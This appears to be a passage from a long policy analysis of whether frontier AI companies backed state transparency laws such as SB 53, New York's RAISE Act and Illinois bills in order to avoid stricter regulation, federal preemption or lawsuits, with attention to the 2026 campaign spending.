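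The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which Congress passed in July 1965, required the single cautious line on each packet that the industry had wanted. Its preemption section, reproduced in a later Supreme Court case on FindLaw, barred anyone from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on the packet. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the act also stopped the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until the middle of 1969. States could not require them either. *The New York Times* called the act "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation" in an editorial quoted by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy.

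The label later helped cigarette manufacturers in court. When a smoker's family sued, the manufacturers argued that the 1965 act and its successor protected them from liability for anything they had done since 1965, according to LSU Law Center's *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims*. In 1992, the Supreme Court accepted that defence for some claims.

Even so, Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in its next tobacco act. The historian Allan Brandt, quoted by Friedman on History.com, calls the 1965 rules "very weak" but thinks they showed that the political process could regulate a very powerful industry. In the table's terms, the label made the subject look closed at first, but later made it easier to return to.

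The tobacco case meets all the conditions above. An agency was about to act, the public was alarmed, and Congress shut out other regulators for about four years. Clements's advice is also direct evidence of intent. The critics of SB 53 named here cite no comparable evidence from an AI company.

SB 53 also has no equivalent of the clause that made the 1965 act so valuable to the industry. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the September amendments prevent California's cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models. But SB 53 does not restrict other states, Congress or a later California legislature.

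### Why did safety groups back SB 53?

The bill did not come from the industry. Encode was already sponsoring it in March 2025, when it was a measure to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Wiener added the transparency requirements in July. Encode's co-sponsors were the Secure AI Project, another safety group, and Economic Security California Action, which also wanted the public computing service that the bill would create.

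The sponsors gave several reasons for the bill in Encode's July announcement. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project wanted the public to be able to see how developers keep their systems secure. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action thought the state should act while "our national leaders dither". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers to warn about AI's dangers, also supported the bill, calling it a step towards addressing the risks.

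These statements came before the September amendments removed the audits, but the sponsors still supported the weaker bill. On 24 September, Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) urged its approval on behalf of organisations including Common Sense Media and several parents' groups. The signatories preferred a modest law right away to a better one that might come too late, arguing that children had suffered for more than a decade because legislators failed to put basic protections in place when social media first appeared.

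Some safety advocates also doubt that the strictest option, requiring approval before release, would work. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, has warned in an article on Encode's website that it could make people less vigilant after release, when developers should still be monitoring and modifying their models. The policy researcher Helen Toner observes in the same article that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. A regulator that examined only releases would miss those risks.

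The support of these groups is good evidence that SB 53 was not simply the industry's law, but weaker evidence about why the companies accepted it. In the worked example, the companies offer a mild but substantial law because it will end the safety groups' campaign, and the groups still do best to accept it. So safety groups could sincerely support a law that the companies accepted for strategic reasons.

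The groups did not consider the matter settled, however. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute applauded the signing as a landmark but wrote that "more work remains" (Kleinman (2025), *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*). Stein-Perlman's own impression was that SB 53 and RAISE were too weak to make much difference, but he deferred to experts he trusted and concluded that both would be substantially good.

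### Was a stricter law available?

Defenders of SB 53 say the realistic alternative was no law. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 63 California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* judged him more likely to sign a bill that required only transparency and followed his own experts' advice. Hamid Ekbia, who directs an AI policy institute at Syracuse University, called SB 53 "perhaps the best that we could hope for" in an anti-regulatory climate (Munoz, 2025, *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*).

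Economic theory allows for this explanation too. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes governments that offer companies publicity and modest help in return for meeting environmental goals. Earlier work had treated such schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation. Lyon shows that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. The two cases look much alike, since each has a weak measure that industry likes and no strong one. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the strong measure could have passed if nobody had proposed the weak one.

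The veto of SB 1047 favours Lyon's explanation, but SB 53 as signed and no law at all were not the only options. Until 5 September, SB 53 itself included fines of up to $10 million and an audit requirement that would take effect later, and nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed that version. New York's legislature had gone further still. The governor was the main obstacle to stricter rules in both states, so the strength of the argument that strict bills had failed depends on why the governors resisted them. If company lobbying persuaded them, the companies can't use that resistance to justify preferring a weaker law.

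Defenders also expect disclosure to lead to better rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. The act also has state officials work on the subject regularly, with one office receiving the companies' reports and another recommending updated definitions every year. The defenders' expectation is plausible, but the first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so legislators who acted in 2026 had little of that evidence.

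### Did stricter laws follow?

The critics' best evidence comes from New York. Americans for Responsible Innovation said in November 2025 that the RAISE Act would require reasonable safety protocols and prohibit the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A month later, Hochul signed it on condition that legislators replace much of the text with language from California's SB 53, which has neither requirement. SB 53 gave her a respectable, milder model to copy, though without it she might have vetoed the bill or weakened it in some other way. Wiener and the safety groups had developed SB 53's text, so it would be odd to blame it on a plan by AI companies. Still, California's weaker law does seem to have helped displace a stronger one in New York.

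Anthropic's support for a stricter law in Illinois is evidence against the idea that it backed California's SB 53 to head off stricter rules, since a company with that aim would be expected to oppose such a law. Legislators from both parties in Illinois and Michigan had introduced bills with independent audits in 2025, and Illinois went beyond the California model in 2026 with SB 315, an audit law. Illinois had its law by early June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so that attack cannot explain why its legislators wanted stricter rules than California's.

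The record in California is less clear. The legislature went beyond disclosure in 2025. *U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills* reports that in the same session it passed AB 316, which prevents defendants from avoiding responsibility by claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. That removes a defence without creating a new duty of care. In August 2026, eleven months after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI was asking the state to add monitoring and security requirements that the act still lacked. This request is hard to reconcile with the view that industry was using the act to head off stricter rules, although it also shows how slowly the promised second step was coming.

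Congress could still give these laws the effect critics fear. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objecting that the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The draft is stronger than the cigarette act in one respect, because it carries penalties of up to $1 million a day. But it would also meet the theory's missing condition, since a state that found the federal rules too weak could no longer do what Illinois did.

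## Did the companies seek protection from state laws and lawsuits in return for disclosure?

The conditions a company attaches to its support for transparency laws are better evidence of its motive than the support itself. A company that supports disclosure because it makes AI safer doesn't need Congress to override state laws or a legislature to block lawsuits in return. Either would save the company money even if nobody read what it published.

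A developer could sincerely want every frontier company to publish a safety framework and still worry about complying with fifty different state laws on the subject, so a request for federal preemption can be made in good faith. That worry does not explain a request for protection from lawsuits by people the company's models have injured. That protection needs a separate justification, such as Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for reducing the liability of firms that meet a real safety standard.

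### What would fifty rulebooks cost?

In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade association CCIA, calculated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by roughly $600 billion by 2035. This is the largest figure in the debate, and CCIA's members have included Google and Meta. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

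Nearly 94 per cent of CCIA's $600 billion estimate depends on its own assumptions about how much state laws slow AI adoption and how much AI raises productivity. If the effect on adoption were half as large, and tax revenue fell in proportion, the total would be about $320 billion. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Wagener counted 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and only a handful of those dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. A hospital's decision to buy an AI tool is unlikely to depend on whether the supplier has to publish a safety framework, so the estimate is poor evidence about the cost of laws like SB 53.

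The argument about compliance is stronger. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made it at a conference on 1 December 2026, which Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He noted that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. He thought inconsistent rules would cost small businesses most and might lead some services to withdraw from certain states.

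Suppose, as in the earlier example, that complying with one transparency law costs $2 million a year, and that each further state adds $500,000 because its law is different. Complying in all fifty states would then cost $26.5 million a year. That is about 5 per cent of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, but only 0.05 per cent for a company with $50 billion. If the states copied each other so closely that each further state added only $50,000, the total would be about $4.5 million, or less than 1 per cent of the smaller company's revenue.

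A mid-sized developer facing state laws that really differ can reasonably fear having to follow fifty sets of rules. That fear is less convincing from the largest companies, and the frontier laws passed so far are much alike. When two of these laws differ only in strictness, such as in how soon a company must report an incident, the company can usually comply with both by following the stricter one. The privacy advocate Butler (2025) argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing laws.

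### Override without replacement

The first major attempt to preempt state AI laws came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on such laws to a budget bill, without any federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

The AI companies were divided over the moratorium, although Butler described the vote as a battle they had lost. Amodei had opposed the moratorium in a June essay for *The New York Times*, although he accepted that a federal transparency standard could eventually replace state laws. OpenAI had preferred federal rules since 2024, and Lehane's letter to California came six weeks after the vote.

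President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the technology industry welcomed the order. Butler's organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no power to cancel state laws.

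At least one frontier developer has challenged a state AI law in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The original act was not a frontier safety law like SB 53, but it was stricter than the disclosure-based law that replaced it after a developer sued.

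### The White House and Utah's transparency bill

In Utah, the administration opposed HB 286, a bill that would have required little more than disclosure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, proposed it. The bill applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and placed its heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) adds that penalties would not have exceeded $1 million.

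HB 286 closely resembled SB 53 but also required a child protection plan for large chatbots that minors were likely to use. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". The bill died in the Senate, but Fiefia won a seat there and plans to reintroduce it. Since HB 286 was so mild, the administration probably objected to any state regulation of frontier developers. The letter is evidence of the administration's aims, but neither outlet connects it to a request from a company.

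In a legislative framework on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's Schruers praised the framework's urgency and warned that an overly restrictive approach might face legal challenges. CCIA evidently wanted the national rule to be light as well as uniform, and the cost of complying with fifty sets of state rules explains only why it wanted uniformity.

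### The Great American AI Act

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June 2026, offered much more in exchange for preemption. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and, every six months, hire licensed independent auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems. In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate the development of AI models. The federal transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them.

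The override was broader than the new federal safety rules. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office acknowledged that it would block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk. A state duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047 would probably also have counted as regulation of development, so no state could have imposed one during the three years.

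Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the technology trade associations Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft, while unions and consumer groups criticised its preemption clause. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court to get state measures struck down.

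Some safety advocates liked the duties but thought they came with too much preemption of state law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it overrode so many state laws. If companies publish more under federal law but no state can respond to what they publish, the public may be worse off.

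### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into several bills and put the main safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) asks more of the companies than SB 53 does. Its duties depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months:

- Every developer that trains a model above the compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP in the sponsors' summary, must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
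- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish and follow a safety framework. Each year an outside auditor must check whether they complied with it.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether their precautions are adequate. Adequate means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

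A company that wanted to escape SB 53 would gain little by accepting this bill instead. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California left those requirements to the companies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

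The July text would have prevented states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to catastrophic risk in three areas: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so the sponsors meant to override existing laws as well as future ones. The override had no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

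The clause would also have left some gaps. It protected anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while most of the federal duties applied only to the biggest spenders. If a smaller company developed a dangerous model cheaply, no state could have required it to publish a safety framework. The bill let Commerce officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could not have extended the federal duties to such a company. The duty to publish a framework would have begun a year after the bill became law, but the text did not delay the override to match, so California might have had to stop enforcing its framework requirement months before the federal one began.

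Trahan changed her proposal after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Her outline, released on 19 November, would turn the clause into a federal floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not yet published the full text.

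| Federal measure | State laws affected | Duties on developers in return | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moratorium (2025)** | AI laws in general, for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate |
| **Executive Order 14365 (December 2025)** | Those the administration considers onerous, through lawsuits and funding conditions | None | Cannot repeal state laws by itself |
| **White House framework (March 2026)** | Depends on what Congress enacts | A "minimally burdensome" national standard | Not enacted |
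| **Great American AI Act draft (June 2026)** | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety frameworks and audits every six months | Split into separate bills |
| **FRONTIER Act (July 2026)** | Disclosure, audit and incident reporting rules on catastrophic risk | Frameworks that meet minimum standards, audits, and emergency orders | Under revision |
| **FRONTIER Act outline (November 2026)** | Only laws less protective than the bill | As in July, with more reporting | Full text unpublished |

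A federal floor would give companies less than they wanted, because states could still pass stricter laws. It could also lead to disputes over which law is more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but define an incident narrowly, while the federal law allowed more time but covered more incidents.

In September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure and third-party audits as measures that both large developers and safety advocates supported, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). This is some evidence of what the developers would accept, but he was not describing support for a federal floor. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July version, although Schruers said in December that "preemption for its own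 sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonised national approach.

The companies' response to the floor will be better evidence of their motives than their earlier calls for one national standard. A floor would raise weak state laws to a common level and leave stricter ones in place. A company that mainly fears inconsistent state laws should find some value in that, but one that mainly fears strict rules would gain almost nothing. None of the speakers at the December conference expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law soon, and Butler did not think the president would sign one within a year.

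### OpenAI's reverse federalism

In June 2026, Semafor reported that OpenAI had adopted a "reverse federalism" approach, urging Congress to build on existing state measures. States would pass laws first, and Congress would use their text for a national law. This approach differed from that of the Republicans who tried to block state laws before Congress had written any rules.

In reverse federalism, a company supports similar bills in several large states, which gives it something close to a national standard while Congress is deadlocked. It then asks Congress to adopt that standard and replace the state laws. This works better if the states don't differ much, whereas in the usual account of American federalism, states try different policies and Congress learns from the results. OpenAI told Fortune in April that it hoped state laws would "inform a national framework", and an Illinois bill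 it supported that spring would have stopped applying once federal rules overlapped with it.

OpenAI has an innocent reason to work this way, since Congress may trust rules that companies already follow in several states. The approach also solves most of the patchwork problem before Congress acts. In the example above, the cost of fifty state laws fell from $26.5 million to $4.5 million when states copied each other closely. Once the laws are nearly the same, an override mainly stops the next state from going further.

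Someone familiar with the industry's thinking suggested such a motive to Semafor, complaining that "states are getting out ahead of the federal preemption" and that companies were growing impatient. But the laws OpenAI wanted Congress to build on included SB 315, the Illinois audit law that Anthropic also supported. A company that only wanted to make the weakest state law national would have preferred SB 53. Building on state laws would head off strict rules only if Congress copied a mild one and barred states from going further, so it matters whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules.

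### A liability shield in Illinois

The clearest proposal to exchange disclosure for protection from lawsuits was SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have exempted developers from liability for "critical harm" if they met certain conditions. The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

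To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol had to summarise subjects such as testing, risk thresholds and security, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A company that published nothing would have lost the shield, but the bill set no other penalty.

Suppose a model acting alone disrupts equipment at several hospitals and 120 people die. Their families sue the developer for negligence. Without the shield, they can argue that a reasonable company would have tested the model more thoroughly. With the shield, the developer's lawyers produce the protocol, the report and records showing that the company followed its own procedures. The families then lose unless the court finds that the company caused the deaths intentionally or recklessly.

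If 90 people had died in the same way and the damage had been less than $1 billion, the shield would not have applied and the families could have sued for negligence. The bill therefore protected a careless company only when the harm was very large. The shield would also not have covered the earlier example of criminals using a model to break into one hospital's network, because people directed the attack.

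The shield could also have weakened the developer's reason to take precautions. In the example based on Shavell's work, a company faced an expected bill of $25 million for a possible attack, which would justify spending $10 million on a safeguard that removed the risk. If victims could prove recklessness in only one of every twenty cases they would otherwise have won, the expected bill would fall to $1.25 million, and the safeguard would no longer pay for itself. But a company that knew of a serious danger and ignored an inexpensive remedy might well be reckless, and its own published test results could help prove it, so the shield would have given the most protection to a company that never looked hard for the danger.

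Disclosure can help a defendant even without such a law. A developer can present its safety framework as evidence of reasonable care, although victims can use the same document against the developer. SB 1047 would have made the quality of the protocol one of several factors for the court to consider. SB 3444 would have made a published protocol, along with the report, a complete defence against claims of carelessness, however weak the protocol was.

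OpenAI defended the bill by saying its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Legal scholars who spoke to Munis were not persuaded. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law does not usually require victims to prove intent or recklessness when a company engages in very dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because the companies would get near total protection in return for very little. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument also gives little support to OpenAI's position, because the bill set no safety standard.

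One provision of SB 3444 closely resembled Lehane's request to California the year before. A developer with a similar protocol could have met the publication conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements or by making a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already signed the EU Code and agreed to federal testing, so it would have needed to do little more to qualify, though the resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the provision. The bill would also have accepted compliance with a similar law in another state, so following SB 53 might have been enough to gain immunity in Illinois.

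Cesar Fernandez, who manages Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates its scope, since the bill did not protect developers from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct. But he was right that the protection was far greater than the duties attached to it. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children.

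Anthropic's stance fits its 2024 position on SB 1047, when it asked for developers to share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. The stance is good evidence that the company did not back transparency in exchange for legal protection, because it could have had both in Illinois. Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is weaker evidence, because OpenAI would probably have faced more claims involving children than Anthropic. Lehane says more than a billion people regularly use OpenAI's products.

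The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that it never left committee. The Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Within two weeks OpenAI was urging Congress to build on SB 315 instead, so its support for disclosure, and even for audits, did not depend on getting a legal shield. But because the shield had already failed, it is hard to know whether OpenAI had changed its mind or accepted what it could get.

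### Would federal preemption block injury claims?

A federal law can replace state disclosure duties without blocking lawsuits over injuries. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that only attorneys general can enforce the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. A hospital harmed by a model therefore could not sue a developer for breaking those laws and would have to sue under ordinary law, such as negligence.

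The July text of the FRONTIER Act preserved state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers. These should include negligence law and the public nuisance and unfair competition laws that California used against OpenAI in November. The exception matters because companies can argue for a broad reading of a preemption clause, as cigarette manufacturers did when they used the federal labelling law against smokers' claims. An AI developer might similarly argue that a jury verdict against it for failing to warn the public amounts to a state disclosure rule, but the exception would make that argument much harder.

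It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act would override a state law that imposed special liability on AI developers. Such a law would target developers, so the exception for general law would not protect it. But the override probably would not apply, because the law would not require disclosure, audits or incident reports. A state could therefore lose its power to require a safety framework but still hold developers liable for a disaster. In Illinois, SB 3444 would instead have encouraged companies to publish a framework and removed most of their liability for a disaster.

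## What do lobbying and campaign money show?

Political spending by frontier AI companies and their leaders can be compared with their public positions. In the 2026 elections, two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stricter rules. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, and Anthropic gave money to Public First's nonprofit.

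A donation from a company's own funds is a decision by the company. An executive's personal donation is weaker evidence of the company's views, because colleagues may not share the executive's opinions. An investor's donation is even weaker evidence about the companies in which it holds shares.

### Who funded Leading the Future?

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It passes money to sister committees, mainly Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. According to Citation Needed's spending compilation, *Leading the Future*, the network's main aim is a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules.

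The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake's method was to build a huge fund, support friendly candidates in both parties and punish those who opposed the rules it wanted.

Most of Leading the Future's money came from two sources. Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, gave $25 million in August 2025 and another $25 million in February 2026. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists the February payment under the firm's management company and attributes half to each founder, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) does not list OpenAI itself among the top donors.

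The filings don't account for all the money the network claimed. It told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the lead committee had raised only about $50 million by the end of that year. The rest may have been pledges, or it may have gone to nonprofits such as Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

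Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. By mid-February 2026 the network had spent $1.1 million attacking him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The total eventually reached $8.2 million.

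Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, but his defeat is weak evidence that the attacks worked, because Public First spent more to help him than the attackers spent against him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million on the race. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies that it spent closer to $13 million.

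The campaign against Bores is better evidence of what Leading the Future's donors wanted. By Citation Needed's count, the network spent $37.3 million on 50 races. It spent $8.2 million of that opposing Bores and essentially all the rest supporting other candidates.

Most of the attacks also came after Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, so beating Bores could not have stopped the law. His defeat could have kept a likely advocate of regulation out of Congress or warned other legislators not to sponsor similar bills. Both aims fit the charge that parts of the industry wanted to prevent strict rules. But that charge would apply to Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, and Andreessen Horowitz had never claimed to support such laws.

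Brockman's gift is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position. When he made it, OpenAI was also complaining about a patchwork of state rules. But by June 2026, the company was urging Congress to build on state laws, while the network he had funded was campaigning against a lawmaker who had written one of them.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent if the company wants to control the drafting wherever legislators write the rules. That explanation fits the facts, but it would also fit almost any company that lobbies.

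According to NDTV Profit, Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after "massive pushback" from many OpenAI employees following the Bores race. Their objections are a good reason not to treat his donations as the view of everyone at OpenAI, and suggest that they thought his money reflected on the company.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Public First set up its network to counter Leading the Future, which had formed a few months earlier. Brad Carson, one of its founders, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026. A quarter of that arrived in ten days in late June, which the organisers attributed to anger about the spending against candidates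 like Bores.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company said it wanted transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposed federal preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. It denied that the policies were meant to benefit itself or hold back smaller developers, and said that good rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

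In July, Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million, bringing the total to $40 million, and said the group could not use either gift to influence an election. The February announcement had mentioned public education but no such ban, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the first gift as money for candidates.

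The ban on election spending may make less difference than it seems. Suppose a group has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend $10 million on public education and $20 million on elections. If a company gives it $10 million for education only, the group can spend all $30 million from the other donors on elections. Anthropic could therefore have helped Public First's candidates without paying for any advertisements. But because of the ban, Public First's support for Bores is poor evidence of what Anthropic thought of him.

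Anthropic's stated aims fit its earlier positions, and some also fit its commercial interests. Export controls would make it harder for Chinese rivals such as Moonshot to get chips. In July the company also asked for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival uses one company's model to train its own. A company would want these measures whether it feared Chinese military use of AI or mainly feared losing customers.

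### Do the payments match the public positions?

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a *New York Times* report that Meta had allocated $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI in 2026. This was Meta's largest reported commitment, and about as much as Public First says it spent on the midterms. Meta had registered no position on SB 53 the year before, and the allocation suggests that its silence did not come from a lack of interest in state policy. But state officials also decide many other things that matter to Meta, including whether it can build data centres.

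| Who paid | Amount | Recipient | Comparison with public positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Andreessen Horowitz** | $50 million | Leading the Future | Matches the firm's opposition to SB 1047 |
| **Greg and Anna Brockman** | $25 million | Leading the Future | Matched OpenAI's preference for federal rules in 2025, but conflicts with its 2026 request that Congress build on state laws |
| **Anthropic** | $40 million | Public First Action, for uses other than elections | Matches its support for transparency laws and its opposition to preemption without strong safeguards |
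| **Dario Amodei** | $1 million | Public First's network | Matches Anthropic's position |
| **Meta** | $65 million allocated | State elections | Meta registered no position on SB 53 |

A large payment shows that the payer cared about the result, and a mismatch like Brockman's shows that a company and its leaders may want different things. Neither shows what anyone believes about the danger of AI. Anthropic's gifts would be better evidence of sincerity if they had been a real sacrifice. But if its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, it took in $40 million in less than six hours. A company could easily spend that on a cause it believed in, its reputation, or both.

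### How did the candidates do?

According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future had supported many candidates in safe seats, and Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The success rates therefore differ mostly because the networks chose different candidates.

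Leading the Future lost when it did take a risk in November. Together with a related committee, it spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her defeat was part of a national swing to the Democrats, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that voters' opposition to data centres helped shape key races. It would be hard to separate the effect of the committees' money from the effects of the swing and of that opposition.

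Of the legislators who wrote the two best-known state transparency laws, Bores lost his primary and Scott Wiener won a seat in the House. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won with Public First's help.

Campaign spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement. The Leading the Future network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later backed state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won.

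A network trying to stop legislation needs few reliable allies, though. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate. The network can succeed by persuading 41 senators to do nothing, while Public First has to win over a much larger group and get the president's signature.

### How much did the companies spend on federal lobbying?

Companies must also report each quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Anthropic and OpenAI both set spending records in each of the first three quarters of 2026. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*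 (2026).

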